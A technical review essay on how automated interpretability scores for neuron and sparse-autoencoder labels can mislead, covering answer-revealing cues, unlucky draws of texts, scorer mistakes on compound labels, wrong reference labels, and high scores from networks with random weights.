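The experts wrote 143 near misses, and the researchers measured the latent's activation on each. Many of these phrases, unlike random text, lie close to the boundary between what activates the latent and what doesn't. A scorer could judge the same phrases twice, once with the correct label and once with a slightly broader one, such as "times of day" for the "p.m." latent.

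## When a score accepts a wrong label, what is at fault?

Suppose a researcher knows that a unit responds to Arabic script, yet the label "non-Latin script" scores as high as the correct one. The fault may lie in the scoring formula or in a sampling method that rarely picks Russian or Hebrew text. There are four other possible causes: the scoring items may reveal the answer even to a scorer that ignores the label, the draw of texts may be unlucky, the scorer may misapply the correct label, or the researcher may be wrong about the unit. A known feature helps to separate these causes because a program can often apply each label perfectly, which shows what a scorer that made no mistakes would do. Scorer mistakes are probably the most serious of the four, since they can make a simple wrong label outscore a more complicated correct one in draw after draw.

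### Items that give away the answer

Chen's mark-counting rule scored 0.969 on Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing runs for GPT-2 small, while the language models that read the labels scored 0.838. The rule scored so well because the software marks active and inactive texts differently. In a text that activates the latent, the software marks only tokens with at least 30 per cent of that text's highest activation. In an inactive text, it marks the average number of active tokens per activating text, including weakly active ones, rounded up. Inactive texts therefore tend to have more marks.

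Chen had to give the counting rule the number of marks in the inactive texts, but other rules don't need that information. One returns yes if the marks form a single unbroken stretch of tokens, so it needs only one item at a time. On 500 further features it reached 0.913, compared with 0.844 for the language models. On the 27 stored runs for Gemma 2 2B, it did worse than the language models, though the counting rule still did much better than them.

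Simulation has a similar problem if the texts are cut around the strongest activation. Neuronpedia's stored texts for GPT-2 small are 17 tokens long, and the activation peaks on the middle token in 91 per cent of the texts that activate the feature. Predicting activity only on the middle token gave an average correlation of 0.72 across 49 features. Jev, a commercial model that picks from fixed answer options instead of writing text, scored 0.48 on the same texts with the real labels.

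Cues like these can raise the score of any label, right or wrong. Suppose a scorer would get 1.00 with the correct label and 0.90 with a slightly wrong one, and a rule that ignores the label gets 0.97. If the scorer follows that rule on a random half of the items, the two scores become 0.985 and 0.935. The wrong label now scores higher than it should, and the gap has halved, but the correct label still has the higher score. The order could change if the scorer relied on the cue more with one label than with the other, which might happen if one label is vague and gives the scorer little other information.

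The stored scorers don't seem to use the number of marks as a cue, but position is less clear. Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted activating texts 24 percentage points less often when the middle token was unmarked, while for Llama 3.1 70B the difference was only 4 points and could be chance. Texts with an off-centre peak may be harder to judge, but that should have clearly lowered Llama's acceptance rate too.

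The most direct test is to rebuild the items without the cue. Chen gave the inactive texts the same patterns of marks as the activating ones, after which the counting rule did no better than guessing (0.499). Llama's score changed by only 0.001. With a known feature, a researcher could score the correct label and the wrong one on both versions of the items. If the two labels score the same on the original items but differently on the rebuilt ones, the cue was at fault.

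### What a score has to beat

Chen proposes a standard for deciding whether a score is evidence about a label. Let $S_G$ be the highest score that any rule in a chosen set reaches without using the label or the text. If $t$ is the label and $\tilde t$ is a shuffled label, taken from another feature, the scorer $f$ must satisfy

$$\text{score}(f; t) > S_G \quad \text{and} \quad \text{score}(f; \tilde t) \le S_G$$

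The stored fuzzing scores fail because 0.838 is below 0.969. The simulator Jev passes because it averaged 0.331 with real labels on text cut to remove cues, where the best position rule reached 0.015. With shuffled labels on the same text, Jev averaged 0.013.

A simulation score can also be high because the scorer finds the right texts but not the right tokens. Chen separates the two by splitting the correlation:

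$$r = r_w\sqrt{(1-B)(1-\hat B)} + r_b\sqrt{B\hat B}$$

Here $r_w$ is the correlation between the true and simulated activations after subtracting each text's average from its tokens' activations, and $r_b$ is the correlation between the texts' true and simulated averages. $B$ is the share of the variance in the true activations that lies between texts, and $\hat B$ is the same share for the simulated ones. A simulator that gives every token in a text the same value can't score above $\sqrt{B}$.

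In the three short texts from the first section, a months unit has an activation of 8 on "June" in one text and 6 on "April" in another, and is inactive on the third, a sentence about a dog. The label "names of months" scored 0.96, of which 0.89 comes from within texts and 0.07 from between them. With a vaguer label, "sentences that say when something happened", a simulator might predict 5 for every token in the first two texts and 0 for every token in the third. That would score 0.31, all of it from between texts. A prediction that gives every token in a text the same value can score at most 0.32.

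The split also affects how to interpret comparisons between scorers. On 400 neurons from OpenAI's release, Jev averaged 0.197 and GPT-4's original simulations averaged 0.160. About three quarters of Jev's lead came from predicting which texts activated a neuron more. Predicting each text's true average activation for every token in it would have scored 0.288, higher than either model, but a scorer would need to know those averages in advance.

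None of this shows that published rankings are wrong, as Chen stresses. Jev's scores on the stored texts ranked the 49 features much as its scores on the randomly cut texts did (rank correlation 0.73), and less like the middle-token rule (0.51). By a criterion Chen had fixed in advance, this did not count as harm to the ranking. That is weak reassurance, since the criterion never detected harm even when Chen planted a position cue on purpose, perhaps because the cue raised the scores without changing the order much. In another check, removing the mark cues shifted the difference between two autoencoders for Gemma 2 9B by only 0.004, compared with a published difference of 0.03, but the scorer in that check hadn't reproduced the published order in the first place.

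### Why a shuffled label is too easy to reject

A scorer that passes Chen's standard must use the label, but may use it very loosely. In the illustrative corpus for the Arabic-script unit, "non-Latin script" had a balanced accuracy of 0.996, although it was wrong for about 87 per cent of the texts it covered. Rules that ignore the label get about 0.5 if the items contain no cues, and a shuffled label such as "legal terms" would also get about 0.5. "Non-Latin script" therefore passes both parts of the standard as comfortably as "Arabic script" does.

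A label from another feature is usually wrong about almost every text that activates the unit, so a scorer can reject it with only a rough idea of the subject. A subtly wrong label agrees with the correct one on most texts, so catching it requires the ranking test, which checks whether the correct label also scores above one that is slightly too broad or too narrow. This test requires a known feature, because otherwise there is no established correct label to compare.

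Chen came closer to such a test by having Jev score all 105 labels that Neuronpedia held for the 49 features, at least two for each. When Chen split a feature's texts into halves, the top-scoring label differed between the halves 25 per cent of the time for the stored texts and 31 per cent for the randomly cut ones. Nobody knows which of these labels is correct, but if the top label can change from one half to the other, a wrong label may well score highest on a single small sample.

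### An unlucky draw of texts

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* measured how much scores depend on which texts are drawn. The study used one autoencoder for Pythia-160M, a small language model, and another for Apertus-8B, a larger one. For each latent, the researchers drew ten texts at random from the 100 that activated it most. Gemini Flash, a language model, wrote a label from those texts and then scored it. The researchers repeated this five times, with a new draw and a new label each time.

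Latent 2208 got nearly the same label every time. The average similarity between its labels was 0.964, where 1 means identical. Yet its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, while its detection score was 0.65 on all five draws. Someone who saw only one simulation score could have accepted or rejected the label, depending on the draw.

To summarise such changes over many latents, the study uses the intraclass correlation:

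$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

The numerator is the variance between latents, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance between repeated scores for the same latent. A value near 1 means that each latent keeps its score when something else changes. A value near 0 means that a latent's repeated scores differ as much as the scores of different latents do, and estimates can fall slightly below 0. These are the results for Pythia-160M:

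| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw of texts | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| Text corpus | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Explainer | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

For the last row, the researchers rephrased each label and kept the scoring texts the same. Simulation and detection scores barely changed, so wording can't explain much of their instability under new draws. Fuzzing scores were unstable even when only the wording changed. However, the same model wrote the paraphrases and scored them, so another scorer might be more sensitive to wording.

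The low values in the first row have different causes. Detection scores varied little between latents, with a standard deviation of about 0.05, so even small changes between draws produce a low ICC. For simulation, the average score over all the latents was 0.52 on one draw and −0.12 on another. With more than 200 latents, random variation in individual scores should nearly cancel out, leaving the averages within a few hundredths of each other. Something that affected most of the latents at once must have changed between draws, but the study doesn't identify it.

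Its version of simulation is also unusually coarse. The scorer predicts one number per text, whereas Bills and colleagues asked for one per token. With only 20 numbers, for example, a correlation has a standard deviation of about 0.23 when there is no true relationship. The range for latent 2208 may therefore overstate how unstable simulation is when a scorer predicts values for hundreds of tokens.

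The labels for latent 2208 were only nearly identical, and high similarity can hide a small but important difference in meaning. For example, "names of months" and "names of months in the first half of the year" would probably count as similar. A known feature removes this doubt because the researcher can keep the exact wording of the correct and wrong labels and redraw only the texts. The researcher should score both labels on the same texts each time, so that an easy or difficult draw affects them equally.

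Suppose the correct label scores 0.05 higher than the wrong one on average, but the difference has a standard deviation of 0.2 from draw to draw. If the differences are normally distributed, the wrong label scores higher on about 40 per cent of single draws. Averaging 25 draws reduces this to 11 per cent, and averaging 64 reduces it to 2 per cent.

Redrawing won't help if the sampling method almost never picks a text that separates the labels. In the earlier example of a unit active on one input in 1,000, only one draw in 40 included an input that showed the broad label was wrong, so five draws would all end in ties about 88 per cent of the time. A ranking that changes between draws suggests luck, but repeated ties suggest a problem with the sampling method, the formula or the scorer.

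### A scorer that misapplies the correct label

The clearest measurements of this fault come from *UNMASK*, in which Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) looked for superficial patterns that text classifiers rely on, such as the word "never" in a sentence, and wrote each pattern as a line of code. To test whether a language model could replace the code, they wrote ten test rules and had three models judge 99 samples against each rule. The code is always right, so any disagreement with it is the model's mistake.

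| Type of rule | Qwen3-32B | Gemini Flash | Gemini Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, such as containing a keyword | 99.5% | 97.0% | 97.5% |
| Compound (two conditions, or a negation) | 84.8% | 71.4% | 58.2% |
| Substring or whole word | 96.0% | 91.2% | 87.5% |
| Counting, such as more than two commas | 99.0% | 90.9% | 80.3% |
| All rules | 93.9% | 86.4% | 79.3% |

The rules describe sentences rather than units, but the task is essentially detection, which means deciding whether a description fits a text. The percentages imply only two or three rules of each type, so the sample is small. They also measure plain agreement, so the accuracy on rare features could be better or worse than it looks. Larger models would probably make fewer mistakes, but researchers often choose cheap scorers because they have so many latents to score, and *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* itself used a Gemini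 Flash model.

Compound rules matter most because a correct label is often compound and the subtly wrong one is often simple. For example, the wrong label "the word 'the'" omits the second condition in "'the' in mathematical text", and "country to capital" omits the negation in "country to capital, except in Asia". A scorer that applies compound rules poorly will therefore penalise the more accurate label.

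The table makes it possible to estimate by how much. Suppose a unit is active only when a text contains a certain keyword and also meets a second condition. The correct label states both, and the wrong label mentions only the keyword. Let $f$ be the share of inactive texts that contain the keyword. If Gemini Flash makes mistakes at the rates in the table, equally often on active and inactive texts, the balanced accuracies are

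$$\text{BA}_{\text{correct}} = 0.714, \qquad \text{BA}_{\text{wrong}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(0.97 + 0.97(1-f) + 0.03f\big) = 0.97 - 0.47f$$

The wrong label scores higher unless more than 54 per cent of the inactive texts contain the keyword. For Qwen the threshold is 30 per cent, and for Flash Lite it is 83 per cent. Randomly drawn texts will rarely reach any of these levels unless the keyword is very common. Using more texts doesn't solve the problem, because averaging reduces random error but not the scorer's consistent mistakes. This may be why, in Parkhamchuk and Payne's example, the simple label "so far" scored higher on detection than a person's fuller label.

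Substring rules matter for token detectors. A scorer may count "start" as containing the word "art", or miss the letters "art" inside "start" when the label covers those letters anywhere in a word. Counting rules matter for units that track position or quantity, such as the compiled unit that computes the fraction of letters so far that are "x".

Chen's results show how much a score can depend on the scorer. On the 400 neurons from OpenAI's release, with the same labels, texts and formula, Jev scored 0.197, GPT-4 0.160 and Llama 3.1 8B 0.125. Two small open models designed for choosing among fixed options scored 0.012 and 0.000, no better than they did with shuffled labels. Asking Llama about each token separately, instead of about the whole text at once, also lowered its score by 0.057. The two small models' scores don't show that all 400 labels were worthless, but with only one scorer it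 is hard to know how much of a low score is due to the scorer.

When a feature's meaning is known, the researcher can have a program apply both labels to the same items and then recompute both scores. If the correct label scores above the wrong one with the program's answers but below it with the language model's, the scorer is at fault. If the labels tie even with the program's answers, a better language model won't separate them reliably. Ravuru and Srivastava went further and used code instead of language models wherever they needed to detect a pattern. That works for keywords, scripts and counts, but, as they acknowledge, it excludes features that depend on meaning.

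### An answer key that is wrong

Sometimes the score is right and the established label is wrong. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) found a likely case when they compared an AI agent's descriptions of model components with human researchers' published ones. The components were mostly attention heads, which move information between tokens. Tigges and colleagues had described one of them, head 2.6 in Pythia-160M, as a previous-token head, one that attends mainly to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this.

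Haklay and colleagues then checked the head on 150 examples from the Pile, a large collection of varied text. The previous token received the most attention in only 42 per cent of cases. This figure applies only to that head, and it is well above chance, since a head can attend to any earlier token. The label came from a study of one narrow task, in which the model must work out which of two people received something, and it may fit better there than on ordinary text.

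They found a similar problem in a LLaMA-7B circuit that tracks which object is in which box. According to the published description, a large group of heads fetches the object's name, but several of them didn't do so consistently. In both cases the label may describe something real but be too broad. If a tester treated "attends to the previous token" as the correct label for head 2.6, and a label limited to certain contexts scored higher, the result would count as a failure even though the score might be right.

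A model's agreement with the published answer doesn't show that the answer is correct, because the model may have been trained on the paper. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1, the model behind their agent, about a well-known GPT-2 circuit, it listed specific heads and their roles without running any experiments. GPT-5, which judged the agent's answers, also showed signs of having memorised that circuit. Memorisation can't explain all of the agent's success, since its accuracy fell sharply when the researchers scrambled the experimental results heavily enough. Still, a scorer trained on the accepted label may rate it higher for that reason, whether or not it is correct.

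Haklay and colleagues also tried a check that uses no labels. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's output. They measured the effect of each exchange and computed a silhouette score, which is close to 1 when heads are much more alike within groups than between them, and negative when heads tend to resemble another group more than their own. Across five tasks, the published groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21, while random groupings scored between −0.28 and −0.18. The published groupings therefore reflect similarities between heads better than random ones do, but the heads within each group are far from interchangeable.

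A simpler check for a single unit is to see how it responds to inputs on which the two labels disagree. For "Arabic script" and "non-Latin script", these would include Russian and Hebrew texts. If the unit is inactive on them, "non-Latin script" is too broad. If it is strongly active on many of them, "Arabic script" is too narrow. This check doesn't use a scorer, so a scorer's mistakes can't affect it. The texts should be different from those used to work out the original label, since that label was chosen to fit them.

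### Which to check first

The first thing to check is the answer key, because all the other checks assume it is right. It is also easy to test, since the test needs only the network and some inputs on which the labels disagree.

| Possible fault | What to do | What points to this fault |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | Run the unit on inputs where the labels disagree | The unit follows the supposedly wrong label |
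| Draw of texts | Have a program apply both labels to many draws | The ranking changes between draws |
| Scoring items | Test rules that ignore the label, then rebuild the items without cues | The labels tie on the original items but separate on the rebuilt ones |
| Scorer | Compare its answers with the program's on the rebuilt items | The correct label is ahead only with the program's answers |

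The researcher should check the draw next, using a program to apply the labels so that the scorer's mistakes don't affect the comparison. If the labels tie on nearly every draw, the researcher should change the formula or the sampling method before going further, because no scorer can reliably tell apart two labels that give the same answers on the sample.

The researcher checks the items for cues before examining the scorer, because a scorer that relies on a cue gives similar answers whichever label it receives, which looks like a failure to understand the labels. Once the cues are gone, any remaining difference between the program's ranking and the language model's comes from how the model applies the labels. The researcher can then try a stronger model, or ask the model about each part of a compound label separately and have the program combine the answers.

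## Do results on known features carry over to unverified ones?

A score's failures on known features probably carry over to ordinary latents, but its successes may not. If random sampling misses the texts that expose a broad label, it will miss them whether or not anyone has verified the feature. But a score that works well for "Arabic script" may do badly for a feature such as sarcasm, which is harder to define and harder for a scorer to recognise. Tests on unverified units support this caution. Neuron labels with scores near the top of the scale missed half of what activated their neurons, and latents from networks with random weights scored about as well as those from trained ones.

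### How known features differ from ordinary latents

Researchers choose known features because they can say exactly what those features are, but ordinary labels are often much vaguer. Huang and colleagues found the words "related to" in more than 30 per cent of the neuron labels that Bills and colleagues published. One label mentions pizza and related food items, which could mean all Italian food or only the ingredients of a pizza. Another mentions sentence-ending punctuation, "specifically periods", which leaves it unclear whether question marks count. Someone has to decide what such a label means before anyone can judge whether it is slightly too broad.

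Most known features also have a single meaning, unlike many ordinary latents. Paulo and Belrose tested this with a version of their odd-one-out task, using latents from SmolLM2, a small language model. They showed Llama 3.1 70B five texts that all activated the same latent, four from the strongest tenth of its activations and one from the weakest tenth. If most latents only detected whether one property was present, the five texts would look alike, and Llama would pick the weak one about 20 per cent of the time. It did so 51 per cent of the time. Many of these latents must therefore respond to something that comes in degrees, or to something different when weakly active. A latent with several meanings may have no short correct label, in which case the ranking test has no right answer.

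Known features tend to be frequent and literal too. Oikarinen and colleagues' GPT-2 tests used units for the 500 most common tokens. Even in toy models, trained autoencoders yield mostly common features. When Korznikov and colleagues planted features of varying frequency, they recovered almost only the common ones. Some known features are rarer, such as Arabic script, but nearly all are things a program or an annotator can point to, such as a letter, a script or a bird's wing.

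### Why a failure on a known feature still counts

The usual reply is that known features set a minimum standard. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) argues that if a circuit-finding method can't find the right circuit in the paper's small test models, it won't give faithful results in the most advanced language models. By the same reasoning, a score that can't tell "Arabic script" from "non-Latin script" shouldn't be trusted to choose between two descriptions of an abstract idea.

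The strength of this argument depends on why the score failed. Top-and-random sampling rarely catches a label that is too broad for a rare feature. This failure depends only on how often the feature and the extra inputs the label covers occur, so it applies equally to unverified latents. Scorers' trouble with compound labels should also carry over, since many ordinary latents respond to a word only in certain contexts.

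Other failures may be specific to the test. Language models process tokens rather than letters, so labels about spelling are unusually hard for them. Huang and colleagues checked their test sentences by hand and found that more than 95 per cent were valid, and that most of GPT-3.5's mistakes involved spelling and similar properties. A scorer that failed on "words whose third letter is E" might still do well on "expressions of anger".

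Success is harder to generalise from than failure. To rank "sarcasm" above "criticism", a scorer has to recognise sarcasm reliably, and good results on scripts give little reason to expect that it will.

A researcher can sometimes test labels for an unverified latent directly, without relying on results from known features, because the latent's activations are just as easy to record. Recording them on texts where two labels make different predictions shows which label is closer, although a third might be better than both.

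### Whether more realistic test models would help

In InterpBench, Gupta and colleagues tried to make models with known answers more like ordinary ones. They took 85 compiled programs and one circuit found in GPT-2, and for each they trained a new transformer to do the same job in the same way. During training, they ran the program on one input while replacing the output of one component with its output on another input. They did the same to the matching component of the new transformer and penalised any difference between the two results. They also replaced the outputs of components of the new transformer that were supposed to play no part, and penalised any change in its answer.

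Earlier tests relied largely on circuits that researchers had found by hand, and they could not show whether ACDC or Subnetwork Probing was better at finding circuits. On the InterpBench models, ACDC was clearly better (p ≈ 0.0004).

Researchers have debated online how far this approach can go. Supporters argue that researchers could build one realistic model with known answers and check their methods on it, instead of ruling out every possible source of error in every study. They see InterpBench as a first attempt that others could improve. Critics agree that such models are valuable, but argue that researchers who train a model realistically can't be sure it learned the algorithm they expected, while forcing it to learn a particular algorithm may make the training or the algorithm unrealistic. They conclude that nobody should treat a higher score on such a benchmark as progress in itself,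 and that studies still need ordinary scientific controls.

InterpBench's results give a reason for caution about assuming that results on known features carry over to unverified ones. Gupta and colleagues found that their test models had very small gradients, possibly because the models were trained until they passed every check. Subnetwork Probing relies on gradients and ACDC doesn't, so part of ACDC's lead over Subnetwork Probing may come from how the test models were made. However, another method that uses gradients did about as well as ACDC.

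A similar problem affects "model organisms", language models that researchers train to behave in some undesirable way so that others can try to detect it. *The Model Organism Lottery*, by Szablewski, Fornasiere and colleagues, reports that the interpretability of these models depends strongly on how they were trained. Researchers usually train a finished model further on examples of the behaviour or documents about it, which may make the behaviour unrealistically easy to detect.

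The dilemma is less severe for explanation scores. A label usually describes only when a unit is active, and a researcher can measure that without knowing the algorithm. The greater obstacle is that InterpBench's models have so few features. Each model performs a single small task, and Gupta and colleagues say the collection is unsuitable for evaluating natural-language descriptions. They also didn't test sparse autoencoders on it, because they thought the results would mean little.

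### What happened to the highest-scoring neuron labels

Huang and colleagues retested labels for neurons whose meaning nobody knew. These labels were among the highest-scoring 0.6 per cent or so, but their average precision was 0.64 and their average recall 0.50. The low recall may be partly due to the neurons themselves, since many neurons respond to several unrelated things and perhaps no short label could have covered much more.

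The second part of the study asked whether the labels identify neurons that the model uses. Suppose a neuron's label is "years". The researchers would run the model on "The year after 2023 is", but set the neuron to the value it had on "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year, the model should now answer 2001 instead of 2024. They ran tests of this kind for numbers, verbs, times and places, on groups containing from 1 to 100 per cent of a layer's neurons. They formed these groups in three ways:

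| How the neurons were chosen | Effect on the model's answers |
|---|---|
| At random | Small for small groups |
| By the scores of labels about the concept | About the same as random, except for numbers, where it was somewhat larger |
| By how closely their activations followed the relevant tokens | Much larger |

With the third method, the top 20 per cent of neurons in the first layer accounted for about 80 per cent of the layer's effect. The researchers found no task in which changing a single neuron was enough to change the answer in the expected way.

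This result counts against using such labels to decide which neurons to edit. The labels could still be true, because they describe the inputs that activate a neuron, not its effects. A neuron can respond to years even if the model doesn't use it to work out the next year. The third method also had an advantage, since it chose neurons using the same kinds of tokens that appeared in the tests.

Later work has tested what labels predict about a model's behaviour. Paulo and Belrose describe methods that change a latent's activation and score the label on how well it predicts the effect. They also mention mostly negative results from their own attempt to replace a model's real activations with ones that a language model predicted from the labels. *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments* tested whether labelled latents, or either of two other tools,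 would help a language model explain another model's behaviour. None of the three did better than giving it only the transcript, across two target models and three families of predictor. Such tests are closer to how people hope to use labels, but they can't isolate label quality, because an accurate label may be irrelevant to the behaviour being tested.

### High scores from networks that learned nothing

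Another way to test scores on unverified features is to apply them to a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with several versions that had random weights. Llama 3.1 70B wrote labels for 100 latents from each autoencoder and then scored those labels, mainly by fuzzing.

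The random versions scored nearly as well as the trained models in many settings, especially for larger models. The gap was wider for the smallest models, which fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

The researchers also included a control in which the model was trained but received new random numbers in place of a token's usual representation every time the token appeared. Scores for this control were close to chance, which helps explain the high scores for networks with ordinary random weights. In those networks, the word "tasks" always starts out as the same list of numbers, and the random layers keep enough of that pattern for a latent to detect it. In the control, the numbers for "tasks" change with each occurrence, so a latent has no consistent pattern to detect.

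Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens a latent responds to. If $p_t$ is the share of its total activation that falls on token $t$ in its strongest examples, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

With logarithms to base 2, a latent active only on "tasks" has an entropy of 0, and one whose activity is spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if those layers represent more abstract things. In the random models, entropy tended to stay low, and latents with higher entropy tended to have lower scores. Only the trained models had latents that responded to many different tokens and still received high-scoring labels.

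An average score can hide this difference. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 30 per cent of a trained model's latents respond to a single token and score 0.95, while the rest respond to more abstract things and score 0.80. The average is 0.845. If 60 per cent of a random model's latents respond to a single token and score 0.95, while the rest respond to a jumble of things and score 0.70, the average is 0.85. The random model scores slightly higher, although none of its latents represents anything abstract.

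### Why the labels may still be true

The labels can still be correct despite these results. If a latent in a random network is active on "tasks" and nothing else, the label "the word 'tasks'" is correct and deserves a high score, even though the network never learned to detect the word, because the label only describes when the latent is active. But these results undermine the use of a high average score as evidence that an autoencoder has found something the network learned. Heap and colleagues say they don't claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained models than in random ones.

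Some of the labels they list do look wrong, though for a different reason. These are from random versions of the largest model, slightly shortened:

| Token that was active in the three top examples | Label |
|---|---|
| "papers" | The word "papers", often referring to written documents |
| "small" | Adjectives describing size, or nouns described by size |
| "trainers" | People who train others, units of measurement, and abbreviations |
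| "Stark" | Individuals or entities with authority over something |

The first label is too narrow, since one example is about abrasive papers. The second seems too broad. The third is a poor fit for an example about sports shoes, and the fourth has little to do with Tony Stark or the town of Starkville. The explainer's input included more examples than these three, which may account for some odd additions.

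Random networks could therefore be a useful source of known features. A program can list every token that activates a latent, and if there is only one, the correct label is certain. For thousands of such latents, a researcher could then check whether a score ranks the exact label, such as "the word 'small'", above a broader one, such as "adjectives describing size". But these latents would be even more literal than most known features, so good results on them would be weak evidence that the score works on abstract ones.

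### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept parts of the autoencoder at or near random values and did not change the language model. Their autoencoders have separate encoder and decoder weights. The encoder determines when each latent is active, and the decoder holds the direction that each latent adds to the reconstruction. In one version, they kept the decoder's directions close to their random starting points during training (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8). In another, they fixed the encoder's directions at random values and trained only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

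GPT-4o-mini labeled 200 latents of each kind, using a layer of Gemma 2 2B. It wrote each label from up to 15 texts that strongly activated the latent, then judged whether the latent was active on each of 100 texts, half active and half inactive. The score is the share it got right. For BatchTopK, a common design, the fully trained autoencoder averaged 0.90 and the one with a nearly fixed decoder averaged 0.88.

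The researchers conclude that high interpretability doesn't show that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features. This is reasonable for the decoder's directions, but Chanin's shuffling experiment showed that the label score doesn't depend on them. The score depends only on when a latent is active, which the encoder in this version could learn.

Fixing the encoder is the more relevant test, and there the score did notice a difference. Only about 30 per cent of those latents scored above 0.7. For the fully trained autoencoder the share must be at least two thirds. If a share $q$ of its latents scored 0.7 or less and the rest scored at most 1, the average could be no higher than

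$$0.7q + (1 - q) = 1 - 0.3q$$

and an average of 0.90 therefore requires $q$ to be no more than one third. The label score is thus better at distinguishing learned activation patterns from random ones than the comparison of 0.88 with 0.90 suggests. The 30 per cent that did score above 0.7 need not have false labels either. Their directions were random, but the activations they responded to came from a trained language model, and a random direction can happen to pick out texts with something in common.

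### Whether leaving out the label avoids the problem

Paulo and Belrose propose measuring interpretability without labels. They call a latent interpretable if a person can tell texts that activate it from texts that don't, even if no one can put the difference into words. In the final version of their study, which covered 105 latents, people scored above 80 per cent on a third of them and below 30 per cent on about one in seven.

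They also developed a cheaper automatic measure. It uses an embedding model to check whether a new text is closer in meaning to the active examples than to the inactive ones. For a new text $q$ that activates the latent, with $N$ active examples $e_i^{+}$ and $N$ inactive examples $e_i^{-}$, it computes

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_i \cos(q, e_i^{+}) - \sum_i \cos(q, e_i^{-})\right)$$

For a new text that doesn't activate the latent, the two sums swap places. The table shows how each automatic measure correlated with fuzzing scores and with people's accuracy at finding the odd one out.

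| Measure | Uses a label? | Correlation with people | Correlation with fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | No | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Odd one out, judged by a language model | No | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Fuzzing | Yes | 0.77 | 1 |
| Detection | Yes | 0.48 | 0.64 |

Fuzzing agrees with people about as well as the measures without labels do, so leaving out the label didn't make the ranking of latents noticeably more accurate. The correlation of 0.87 in the last column means that a measure that doesn't use labels can account for about three quarters of the variation in fuzzing scores between latents. Differences in fuzzing scores may therefore mostly reflect how clear a latent's pattern is, and only secondarily how well the label describes it. This evidence is slightly confounded, because clear patterns are also easier to label well and because the researchers had trained the embedding model on latents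 with high fuzzing and detection scores.

The task uses no label, so an explainer's mistakes can't lower the score, but it also can't help in choosing between labels. For example, picking out one English text among four Arabic ones is easy, but doing so doesn't show whether the latent would also respond to Hebrew. The odd text comes from texts that activate other latents, so it will rarely resemble the other four closely.

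The method is also unlikely to distinguish a trained network from a random one. Paulo and Belrose didn't test this, but picking out the odd text when four have the word "tasks" marked and one has some other word marked would be about as easy as the method's test gets.

The odd-one-out task is more useful alongside labels than as a replacement for them. If people can easily find the odd text but the label scores badly, the latent probably has a clear pattern and the problem probably lies in the label or the scorer. If people do no better than guessing, a better label may not exist. To extend the ranking test to unverified latents, a researcher could start with those on which people do well, then look for texts that fit one competing label but not another.
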